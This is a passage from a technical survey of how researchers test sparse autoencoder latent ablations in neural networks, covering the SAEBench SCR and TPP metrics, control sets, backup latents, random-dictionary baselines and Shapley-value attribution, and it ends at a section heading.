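At first, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human judge. It received the five texts that most activated each latent and the five words the latent most promoted, then rated how strongly the latent was related to each concept from 0 to 4. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It often rated related latents 0, so the team counted any latent rated 1 or more as related.

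Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, and Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge in SAEBench. The benchmark instead trains a second probe on the misleading cue, such as gender, and removes the latents with the largest absolute $I_i$ for that probe. This test needs much less compute, but it requires labels for the cue, whereas SHIFT can remove cues that nobody has identified beforehand.

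The benchmark calls the resulting score spurious correlation removal (SCR):

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ without retraining. SAEBench averages the score over four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the cue.

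SCR needs data with two sets of labels, so the team added targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs only one. It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and then removes the latents that most support class $i$. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i = j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

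If removing the latents for each class lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 20 points and of the other probes by 2 points, the score is 0.18. TPP ranks latents by their signed $I_i$, because a latent that counts against a class is not part of that class's representation.

Neither test runs the rest of the language model after the ablation. A high score shows that the dictionary separates information a linear probe can use, but not that the language model uses it.

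### Why the two scores are unreliable

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), by a co-author of SAEBench, advises researchers to stop using both TPP and SCR. Chanin first scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. With ten latents removed, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so most small differences between dictionaries would be noise. SCR was steadier, averaging 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, but two dictionaries' SCR scores would still have to differ by about 0.031 for one run of each to separate them reliably.

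Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at many points during training. A useful score should rise as a dictionary improves, but TPP fell in all four when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell in two of the four even when it removed ten. The 2024 study had found that both scores improved with training on average, and that SAEs reached 85% of their final SHIFT score within the first 20 million tokens. These results may be compatible, because Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million tokens, and the scores could rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

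The most damaging check used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to measure directly how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the match between the SAE's decoder directions and the true ones:

| Latents removed | SCR | TPP, features the SAE can learn | TPP, features it has no room for |
|---|---|---|---|
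| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 | +0.71 |

With 500 latents removed, better dictionaries tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The fixed group size may be one reason. If a single latent carries the whole cue, removing ten also deletes nine others, while a dictionary that spreads the cue over many latents benefits from the larger group. TPP has a different problem: it tracked dictionary quality better on features that the dictionaries had no room to learn, where it should have shown no relation.

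SCR and TPP can still distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one, even if they can't reliably rank two working ones. When Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder directions among its latents, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Three other tests in the benchmark barely changed because they depend only on the encoder. Chanin also treats ten latents as the standard group size, whereas SAEBench's main results use 20. At 20, TPP rose during training in three of the four SAEs, but SCR still fell in both SAEs without a nested structure.

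These problems weaken earlier comparisons that relied on the two scores, including those in the hedging study and *ReSAE*. They matter less for the original SHIFT experiment, which measured how well a particular classifier was repaired and didn't use the result to rank dictionaries.

### Comparing rules by what the ablation does

Tiwari and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they ran the rest of the language model after each ablation. In their experiment with true and false statements, described in the first section, they used several rules to choose 16 latents each. They then counted how often removing the group flipped the model's answer, and measured how far it shifted the output of the truth probe:

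| Rule for choosing 16 latents | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sparse mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the probe and gradient lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents with the largest probe weights moved the probe three times as far as removing the group from both lists, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, because removing the latents with the largest probe weights took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the group from both lists.

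The weak result for the gradient is not strong evidence against attribution, because the team ranked latents by the average size of the output's slope along each one, without multiplying by the latent's activation. The slope alone measures what a latent could do if it were active. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the group from both lists does better because its latents are active as well as aligned with the probe. But neither ranking uses activation strength, and the gradient ranking correlated with it at only 0.07, so this explanation needs a separate test.

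The learned mask does take activation into account. It gives each latent a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\Bigl(\sum_i a_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot w) - m\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

averaged over the prompts, where $m$ is the probe's output (both terms inside the square are scaled by its standard deviation). The first term rewards the mask for reproducing the probe's output, and the second pushes unneeded weights towards zero. After training, 30 latents had weights above 0.5, and the team removed the top 16. Only three of these were among the 16 with the largest probe weights. A latent that fires strongly also makes a larger edit when removed, which may account for part of the mask's lead.

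For comparison, the team deleted the probe's entire direction from the activation vector, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing sixteen well-chosen latents therefore had almost the same effect as removing everything the probe measures. The flips didn't make the model more truthful. When the team tested the group from both lists on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The group seems to carry evidence for answering "True", whether or not that answer is correct.

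### How many latents to remove

Removing more latents doesn't always have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed latents from both lists in order of importance, the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents and then fell to 10% with 126. The average logit difference between "True" and "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then rose to 1.87. The last 30 latents had been shifting the output towards "False", so removing them undid much of the earlier change.

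Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in video. They trained a probe to recognise actions such as pushing something from left to right, then set the latents with the largest probe weights to zero without retraining the probe. Here are the resulting accuracies for a standard SAE and for one trained to keep the same latents active from frame to frame:

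| Latents removed | Standard SAE | Same, random latents | Frame-consistent SAE | Same, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

In the standard SAE, removing the top 50 latents lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, but removing 100 lowered it by only 1.7. That recovery is small, but in the frame-consistent SAE, accuracy rose by more than five points as the number of latents removed went from 10 to 100, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

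Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the recovery to interactions between positive and negative weights in the probe. For example, suppose four latents add 4, 3, −2.5 and −2 to the margin of the correct answer and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3.5. Removing the latents in order of absolute size gives margins of −0.5, −3.5, −1 and 1. The probe gets the answer wrong after one, two or three removals and right again after four. The latents don't interact in the margin. The reversal comes from ranking by absolute size, which mixes latents that support the answer with latents that oppose it.

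Ranking by signed effect avoids this when a researcher wants to remove support for a particular answer. Otherwise, reporting the effect at several group sizes helps, since a single size could fall on either side of the peak. The best size also depends on the model and the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) needed larger groups in larger models, and a wider dictionary may split a feature over more latents than a group of fixed size can cover.

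### Choosing and testing on different data

When a group of latents is chosen for its apparent importance on some data, part of its measured effect on that data may be due to chance. Suppose that none of 16,384 latents has any real average effect, but that their measured effects on a particular sample of prompts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 16 largest measured effects will average about 0.034. If the effects add up, removing those 16 latents together will change the output by about 0.54 on the same prompts, but the expected change on new prompts is zero. This false effect grows with the number of latents searched.

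Testing latents on data that wasn't used to choose them avoids overstating their effect. For the RAVEL test in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to copy between entities, then evaluate it on 3,000 others. Tiwari and colleagues chose latents on half of their statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the group from both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents from the probe's list alone and 1.0% for random latents. The order was the same as in the main experiment, but the gap between the first two groups was smaller. This check did not include the mask, which the team had trained on all the prompts, so the mask's 17.6% may be slightly too high. The risk is limited because the mask's training used the probe's output, not the model's answers.

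Researchers can overfit the group size and training settings as well as the list of latents. In the video study, Dokme and Vishwanath compared types of SAE using the training settings under which ablation had the strongest effect, which probably exaggerates how concentrated the information is. In the 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues increased the group size until the SAEs differed significantly. A researcher who tunes the size or settings this way needs a third set of data for the final test.

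A group can also fail on new data because it is too specific. Marks and colleagues found that the early-layer parts of their grammar circuits mostly handled particular words, which might not appear in the held-out sentences, so they left the earliest layers intact when testing the circuits. A researcher who wants a group to cover a whole concept needs to choose its features using text varied enough to activate them all.

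### Why rankings leave out backups

Separate test data don't help with backups, because removing a backup alone has no effect on any of the data. Both latents in the earlier example $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$ will therefore rank below latents with even tiny effects. A researcher who removes the top 50 may find that the behaviour survives and wrongly conclude that the dictionary doesn't represent it.

Learning a mask can lead to a related error if the mask is trained to preserve the behaviour with as few latents as possible. Either $a$ or $b$ is enough to produce the full output, so the mask will keep one and discard the other. Ablating only the kept latent then has no effect, because the other still produces the full output. To find both, the mask would have to be trained to select latents whose removal destroys the behaviour.

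Ranking latents in rounds can find some backups. The researcher removes the highest-ranked latents, recomputes the attributions in the edited network, adds any latents that have become important, and repeats. Each round takes only one more forward and backward pass per prompt. This works when the first group includes the latents that the backups replace, as in the variant of conditional co-ablation that compares attributions before and after a removal. It fails for $a$ and $b$ because neither ranks high enough to be removed in the first round.

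Labels and decoder directions can help find backup latents that an attribution ranking misses, since they don't depend on single effects. A researcher could start with the latents with the highest attributions, add others with the same label or a similar decoder direction, and remove the larger group. If the effect on the logit margin grows by much more than the added latents' single effects would predict, the ranking probably missed backups.

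## Testing a group ablation against controls

Removing many latents at once can damage a network regardless of what those latents represent. Each removal can move the activation vector further from what the later layers normally receive, so removing a large enough group will lower accuracy on almost any task. A researcher who removes 50 latents labelled "French" and sees the model's French get worse needs to know what effect removing 50 other latents would have had.

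Comparing a group ablation with ablations of random sets of the same size can overturn a result. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Ablating the top-ranked SAE latents did more damage than ablating directions found with probes, but about as much as ablating random sets of latents of the same size. The first comparison alone would have suggested that the ranking had located the important latents. The paper concludes that the internal state matters to the answer, but that the dictionary doesn't localise the computation in particular latents.

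### From equal size to equal energy

The simplest control removes random sets with as many latents as the tested group. This control is often too weak, because most latents are inactive on most tokens. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents with 80 active per token, a random set of nine contains on average $9 \times 80/65{,}000 \approx 0.01$ active latents. The control ablation therefore changes nothing on about 99 tokens in 100, so removing almost any group of active latents will do more damage.

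One improvement is to draw the controls from latents related to the inputs. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looks for latents that signal grammatical violations, and draws its random sets from latents with a nonzero score on the measure used to select the candidates. It also uses grammatical sentences as a control. If the candidates signal violations, ablating them should change the likelihood of ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones, whereas general damage to fluency would affect both.

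A closer control uses latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the ablated ones. Cho and colleagues compared single-word latents with others of similar strength, then split the pairs into quarters by activation strength to check whether the strongest latents produced the whole result. The single-word latents still had larger effects in the weakest quarter, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 (0 means no difference, and 1 means the single-word latent had the larger effect in every pair). In the strongest quarter, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.83.

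For groups, matching each member's strength may not be enough. Two latents, each with an activation of 3, remove a vector of length 4.2 if their directions are perpendicular, 6 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Latents chosen for a shared concept are more likely than random ones to point in similar directions, so controls matched one by one may remove less in total. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the length of the joint edit by adding latents to the control set in random order until the length of their summed contributions is within a set tolerance of the tested group's.

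A group ablation and its control can remove the same total length but distribute it differently across tokens. If the group removes a vector of length 10 on one token and the control removes a vector of length 1 on each of 100 tokens, both totals are 10, since $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10$, but the control disturbs each token only slightly. For this reason, *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* treats matching the total length and matching the length on each token as two different controls.

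Which edit looks stronger can depend on the quantity a researcher matches. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) shows this with edits to the input of a brain-recording model, not to its latents. Filtering out the alpha rhythm changed how often the SAE's latents fired 7.33 times as much as a sham edit did. When both edits changed the signal by the same squared distance, the ratio fell to 1.42, and it was above 1 in only 19 of 27 configurations. Dividing the original responses by the spectral energy removed gave a ratio of 0.28, which made the sham edit look stronger.

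Control sets also vary among themselves. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the matched controls for a group of five latents had a median effect of about 0.03 degrees on the model's estimate of a particle's direction, but a mean of almost 3 degrees, because a minority of the control sets removed a large part of the reconstruction. Compared with that mean, nearly any group would look harmless. A safer summary is the group's rank among its controls, which gives the p-value

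$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with at least as large an effect}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 controls, it is 0.001, which is small enough to allow correction for testing several groups.

Equal-energy controls may still contain latents with little relevance to the task, so a further comparison uses latents tied to other concepts the network might need. If removing the latents for one concept does more damage than removing equally large groups for other concepts, the effect is more likely to be specific to that concept.

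### Nine latents for in-context learning

The July 2026 study *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests groups against controls matched on firing rate and strength. Its four tasks require Gemma-2-2B to work out what to do from the prompt:

- **Copying:** a random string of words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Labelling:** the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with arbitrary labels, and the model must find the triggers among distractors.
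- **Invented rules:** the model completes statements such as "Every storpist is a" from earlier examples.
- **Translation:** the model translates a word after seeing a few translated examples.

The team kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so accuracy before any ablation was 100%. They selected latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples. To avoid latents tied to a few prompts, they also required each latent to be active on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the prompt families. This left a group of 4 to 78 latents per task in each of three dictionaries. They zeroed each group at the final token, kept the error term, and repeated the ablation with 20 control sets of the same size and similar activity.

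The table gives the accuracy after removing the selected latents, followed by the average accuracy after removing a control set, in percent. The number of latents is in brackets.

| Task | Standard SAE | TopK SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
| Invented rules | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
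| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

Removing nine selected latents from the TopK dictionary cut labelling accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the control sets left it at 93.6%. Across the twelve combinations of task and dictionary, removing the selected group lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, always more than removing the controls did on average.

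The paper's significance test compares the selected group with the average control, so it doesn't show whether the group would stand out among individual controls. The reported spread shows that it would. In every combination, accuracy after the targeted ablation was at least four standard deviations below the controls' average. Chance in the selection is also unlikely to explain the result, because the team chose latents for how reliably they fire, not for their effects.

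The matching between the control sets and the selected groups is less reliable. A latent that fires on 90% of a task's examples will usually pass the selection rule, so few equally active latents remain as controls, and the control sets may fire somewhat less often than the selected groups. The team also matched activity but not the length of the joint edit, so selected latents with similar directions could remove more in total than the controls. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 75 points, but either could account for the gap of 2.6 points in the standard SAE's copying group.

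According to the paper, the results don't imply that every selected latent is individually necessary. Ablating all nine together would give the same 18.4% whether one latent caused nearly all of the effect or several could compensate for one another, and even if some were irrelevant latents that fire on every prompt.

### Physical quantities in a particle classifier

In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (November 2026), Neeraj and Sarkar used stricter controls and then repeated the whole test on new dictionaries. They studied a transformer that sorts jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions, into ten types. Each token is a particle, the jets are simulated, and the unedited model classifies 74.6% of them correctly.

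Neeraj and Sarkar assigned each latent to the physical quantity that its activity tracked best, such as the mass of the jet, and tested every group with at least ten latents. They subtracted the members' contributions from every particle where they fired and kept the error term. For each group, they also removed 999 random groups of the same size from the same dictionary, matching each member on energy, a measure of how much its contribution adds to the activations. Four rules, fixed before they saw the results, decided whether they could claim that the model relied on a quantity:

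1. Removing every latent in the dictionary must lower accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.
2. Latents associated with the jet's two position angles, which should not affect its type, must do no more damage than their controls.
3. The group's energy must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of its controls.
4. The group's effect must remain significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

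All three dictionaries passed the first two rules, and twelve groups passed all four. Removing the jet-mass latents lowered accuracy by 8.1, 4.7 and 6.4 points in the three dictionaries, compared with 1.3, 0.8 and 1.4 points for the average control. In one dictionary, removing the latents for $\tau_1$, a measure of the jet's shape, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, more than removing any of the 999 controls did, but the group failed the energy rule because it had 2.01 times the controls' energy.

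An additional, exploratory test drew the controls only from latents aligned with other physical quantities. Ablating eleven of the twelve groups still did significantly more damage than ablating the controls. The exception was the group for $\tau_{21}$, a ratio that helps distinguish jets with two prongs from jets with one.

Neeraj and Sarkar then trained each dictionary again from two new random seeds, relabelled the latents and applied the same rules. A claim survived if it held in at least two of the three seeds:

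| Quantity | Dictionaries with an initial claim | Dictionaries where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 3 | 3 |
| $\tau_2$ (fit to a two-prong shape) | 3 | 2 |
| Spread of momentum among particles | 2 | 0 |
| Jet width | 1 | 1 |
| $\tau_3$ (fit to a three-prong shape) | 1 | 1 |
| Jet mass without soft radiation | 1 | 1 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve claims survived. The rule is fairly lenient, because the first seed counts towards the required two, so a claim had to succeed in only one of the two new seeds. Four claims held in all three seeds, and three of those were for jet mass. The failure of momentum spread is less clear, because its groups in the new seeds fell outside the permitted range of energy and those runs lacked a fair comparison, although three of the four also missed the significance threshold.

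At most 15% of the latents in each group that survived had a close match in the corresponding group from another seed, even though removing either group had a similar effect. Neeraj and Sarkar also looked for individual latents that had a causal effect, tracked a known quantity and reappeared in another seed. None of the 12,211 latents met all three conditions after correction for multiple tests. The evidence therefore supports claims about groups but not about any individual latent in them.

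The control that Neeraj and Sarkar first planned for that search for single latents was also weak. It compared each latent with random directions that had the same activations. A calibrated test would pass about 5% of ordinary latents, but this one passed 9% to 63%, probably because the network responds to only some directions in its activation space and random directions overlap little with those. Neeraj and Sarkar replaced the test before examining the real results.

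A network may use a quantity even when removing the group of latents associated with it lowers accuracy no more than removing control groups does. In one dictionary, Neeraj and Sarkar found that removing latents associated with the number of particles lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 3.0 for equal-energy controls. But when they erased linear information about that number from a later layer, accuracy fell by 14.4 points, compared with 5.3 for random erasures. The network may count particles only after the layer where they removed the latents, but they did not test this.

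### Carrying an ablation to another dictionary

The jet study compares the total damage done by ablating groups from different dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, also from November 2026, applies a stricter test: whether ablating a single latent changes the output in the same way as ablating its counterpart in another dictionary. It covers three settings, each combining a layer of an image model with a dictionary size. In each setting, the study trains five SAEs from different seeds, samples 128 latents from each, and pairs every sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs. The pairing maximises the total similarity of the decoder directions.

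If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output when the first latent is ablated and $\delta'$ is the change when its match is ablated, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over the same 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that has exactly half the effect in the same direction just passes. The study also builds replacements from several latents, in case one dictionary has split a latent that the other keeps whole. One method adds up to eight latents one at a time, and the other fits a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE.

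| Pairs that pass, out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

In 3,200 attempts per setting, no ablation carried over to SAEs with random, fixed decoder directions. Nor did any carry over when the matches were shuffled among trained latents, so the pairs that passed reflect real counterparts.

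The replacements passed only slightly more often than single matches. If simple splitting had caused most of the failures, adding the pieces together should have fixed many of them. But the study fitted the replacements at the edited layer rather than to the change in output, so a different combination might do better.

Similar directions weren't enough for a pass. At the edited layer, the same kind of error equals

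$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.67, and the second ablation is a poor copy of the first although the directions nearly coincide. This calculation predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 pairs per setting, without running the later layers. But one pair kept passing at the layer and failing at the output on a fresh set of images, with errors of 0.18 and 0.45, so the cheap test can't fully replace the ablation.

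### Random dictionaries as a control

The controls so far test whether the right latents were chosen from a given dictionary. Another control changes the dictionary itself to test whether training it was necessary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values, then scored these SAEs on RAVEL, the fact-editing test described earlier.

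| Dictionary (layer 12, BatchTopK) | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The dictionary with nearly random directions matched the trained one. The difference between their scores, 0.73 against 0.72, was smaller than the variation of 0.04 to 0.05 between seeds.

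However, the "nearly random" directions could still learn more than that label implies. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A unit vector can meet this limit and still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The encoder was also free to learn. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a learned component of about 0.31, the score fell to 0.68. The fully fixed versions did significantly worse in this layer. In two other layers, one of them in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test hardly distinguished them.

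RAVEL also differs from a group ablation in ways that favour random dictionaries. It copies values instead of removing them, and it trains a mask to choose which of more than 73,000 latents to copy. With that many latents, training may find a combination that works even if no single latent matches a feature of the network. The same risk applies to any ablation whose group comes from an optimised search. A drop in accuracy then shows that the chosen directions matter together, but the dictionary may have contributed little more than a large supply of directions. To test this, a researcher can run the same search and joint ablation on a partly random dictionary.

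Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three random baselines on the same data and settings as the dictionary under test, using several seeds, and comparing the dictionary with the baselines on each measure separately. A related baseline is an ordinary SAE trained on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that such SAEs often score about as well as SAEs from trained networks on reconstruction and on how well automatic labels fit their latents.

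Ablation seems to separate trained from untrained better than those scores do. In the jet study, 7.5% of the trained network's latents in one layer passed Neeraj and Sarkar's test for a causal effect, compared with 0.27% for an untrained network and 0.37% for a dictionary trained on shuffled activations. But these results come from single ablations in one model, and Korznikov and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for groups in a language model.

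### What a positive result permits one to say

When a group beats well-matched controls on fresh data, a researcher can say that removing these latents, at these tokens and on these inputs, changes the measured behaviour more than a comparable edit does. For jet mass, Neeraj and Sarkar claim only that latents aligned with mass matter more than random latents of equal energy. They don't conclude that the network computes mass, since the latents could represent something correlated with it. They also treat the loss of accuracy as a lower bound, because the error term and the remaining latents may carry more of the same information.

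An ablation can stop a model from showing a capability without removing it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* suppressed a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but it still understood French, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, remained intact. A researcher who measured only the model's output language could have concluded that the edit removed its knowledge of French.

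The latent may mainly affect the choice of output language. This fits an earlier experiment in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), where changing one latent in one layer switched the output to a target language in up to 90% of cases while largely preserving the meaning. A single edit can only switch the output to a language the model can already write.

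The French study concludes more broadly that edits to SAE latents bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. Suppressing one latent is weak evidence for a claim about all such edits. Comprehension may rely on many other latents, and ablating those together might damage it. The error term may also hold some of the relevant information, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats its length relative to the activation vector as a limit on what edits to latents can establish. If the error term is half as long as the activation vector, removing every latent would still leave a vector half the original length.

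*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes the same distinction for unlearning and argues that output tests can't show whether information has been deleted or only suppressed. It proposes trying to restore the information inside the network instead. For the French latent, testing comprehension was enough to show that much of the model's French had survived. The result supports the claim that this latent is necessary for Gemma 3 to produce French under the conditions tested, but rules out the claim that suppressing the latent removes the model's knowledge of French.

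## Dividing a group's effect among its members

A group ablation measures the total effect of removing a set of latents. Single ablations divide that total correctly only if the latents' effects are additive. If the latents interact, each one's effect depends on which of the others are present, so a researcher has to decide which combinations of the other latents to count.

### Leaving one out and adding one in

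Leave-one-out removes one latent and keeps the rest of the group, so it is the same as a single ablation. Add-one-in removes the whole group and then restores one latent. In the backup case from earlier, $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$ with both activations at 1, the output is 0 with neither latent and 1 with either or both. Leave-one-out credits latent $a$ with $1 - 1 = 0$, while add-one-in credits it with $1 - 0 = 1$. The same is true of $b$, so the credits add up to 0 under leave-one-out and 2 under add-one-in, although removing the pair lowers the output by 1.

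*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) uses the same four outputs to discuss how to divide an investment fund's return among the parts of its strategy. It also considers sequential attribution, which restores the parts one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. These credits always add up to the total, but they depend on the order. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ is restored first gets 1, and the other gets 0.

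### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging the sequential credits over every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the members in $S$ are present, minus the output when the whole group is absent. For a group of $n$ latents, the share of latent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \bigl[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\bigr]$$

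where $R$ runs over all the orders and $P_i$ is the set of latents that come before $i$ in that order. With two backups there are two orders. Latent $a$ gets 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so its share is one half, and so is $b$'s.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe four properties that make this rule attractive. No other rule has all four. The shares add up to the group's total effect. A latent that never changes the output, whichever others are present, gets zero. Two latents that always make the same difference get equal shares. If a measurement is the sum of two others, each latent's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. A researcher can therefore compute shares for each prompt and average them, or subtract the shares for one logit from those for another to get shares of the logit difference.

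Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that leave-one-out can't be a Shapley value under any choice of $v$, except in a degenerate case. A Shapley value averages a latent's effect over different sets of remaining members. Leave-one-out measures only the case where all the other members are present, which has a weight of $1/n$. In a group of 16 latents, the result of ablating one latent alone has a weight of one sixteenth in that latent's share, and the rest comes from runs in which other members are missing too.

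An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the group: 1,024 runs for 10 latents, 65,536 for 16 and over a billion for 30. This is manageable for very small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides an attention head's importance among its three inputs (the query, key and value), which have only eight combinations. For larger groups, researchers usually average over a random sample of orders. A sample of 100 orders for 16 latents takes about 1,500 runs per prompt, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that guarantees on the accuracy of such estimates can be quite loose.

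### What an equal share hides

A latent's share doesn't show what would happen if a researcher removed it. Here are the credits for latent $a$ in three networks, all with activations of 1 and a joint effect of 1:

| Network | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Mutual dependence, $y = ab$ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Independent effects, $y = (a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

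The Shapley value is one half in every network, even though removing $a$ alone has a different effect in each. For a pair, a feature's Shapley value is always the average of its leave-one-out and add-one-in effects, so reporting the two effects separately gives more information than their average.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain the loss of information with another form of the same formula:

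$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{J_S}{|S|}$$

Here $J_S$ is the interaction among the members of $S$, measured by restoring latents. For a single latent, it is the add-one-in credit. The formula splits each interaction equally among the latents involved. In the backup network, $a$ has an add-one-in credit of 1 and half of an interaction of −1. Under mutual dependence, it has a credit of 0 and half of an interaction of +1. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can reliably distinguish between possible models only if those models contain no interactions. They suggest checking whether a purely additive model can match the original model's accuracy. Their work concerns the inputs of predictive models, but the formula holds for any group.

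The shares also depend on how the dictionary divides its features. If a third latent $c$ could also produce the output, so that $y = \min(1,\, a+b+c)$, each latent would get a third. But suppose the dictionary has split one feature into $b$ and $c$. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a researcher can treat several components as a single unit, so that they are always present or absent together. Treating $b$ and $c$ this way gives the pair one half and raises $a$'s share from a third to one half, although the network has not changed.

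The shares also depend on the value that replaces an ablated latent, which is part of the definition of $v$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this definition is often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution and the source of much disagreement between results. If the two backups each have an average activation of 0.5, mean-ablating both leaves $y = \min(1,\, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1$, so the group has no effect to divide and both shares are zero, whereas zero ablation gives each latent one half.

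### Shapley values computed on a probe

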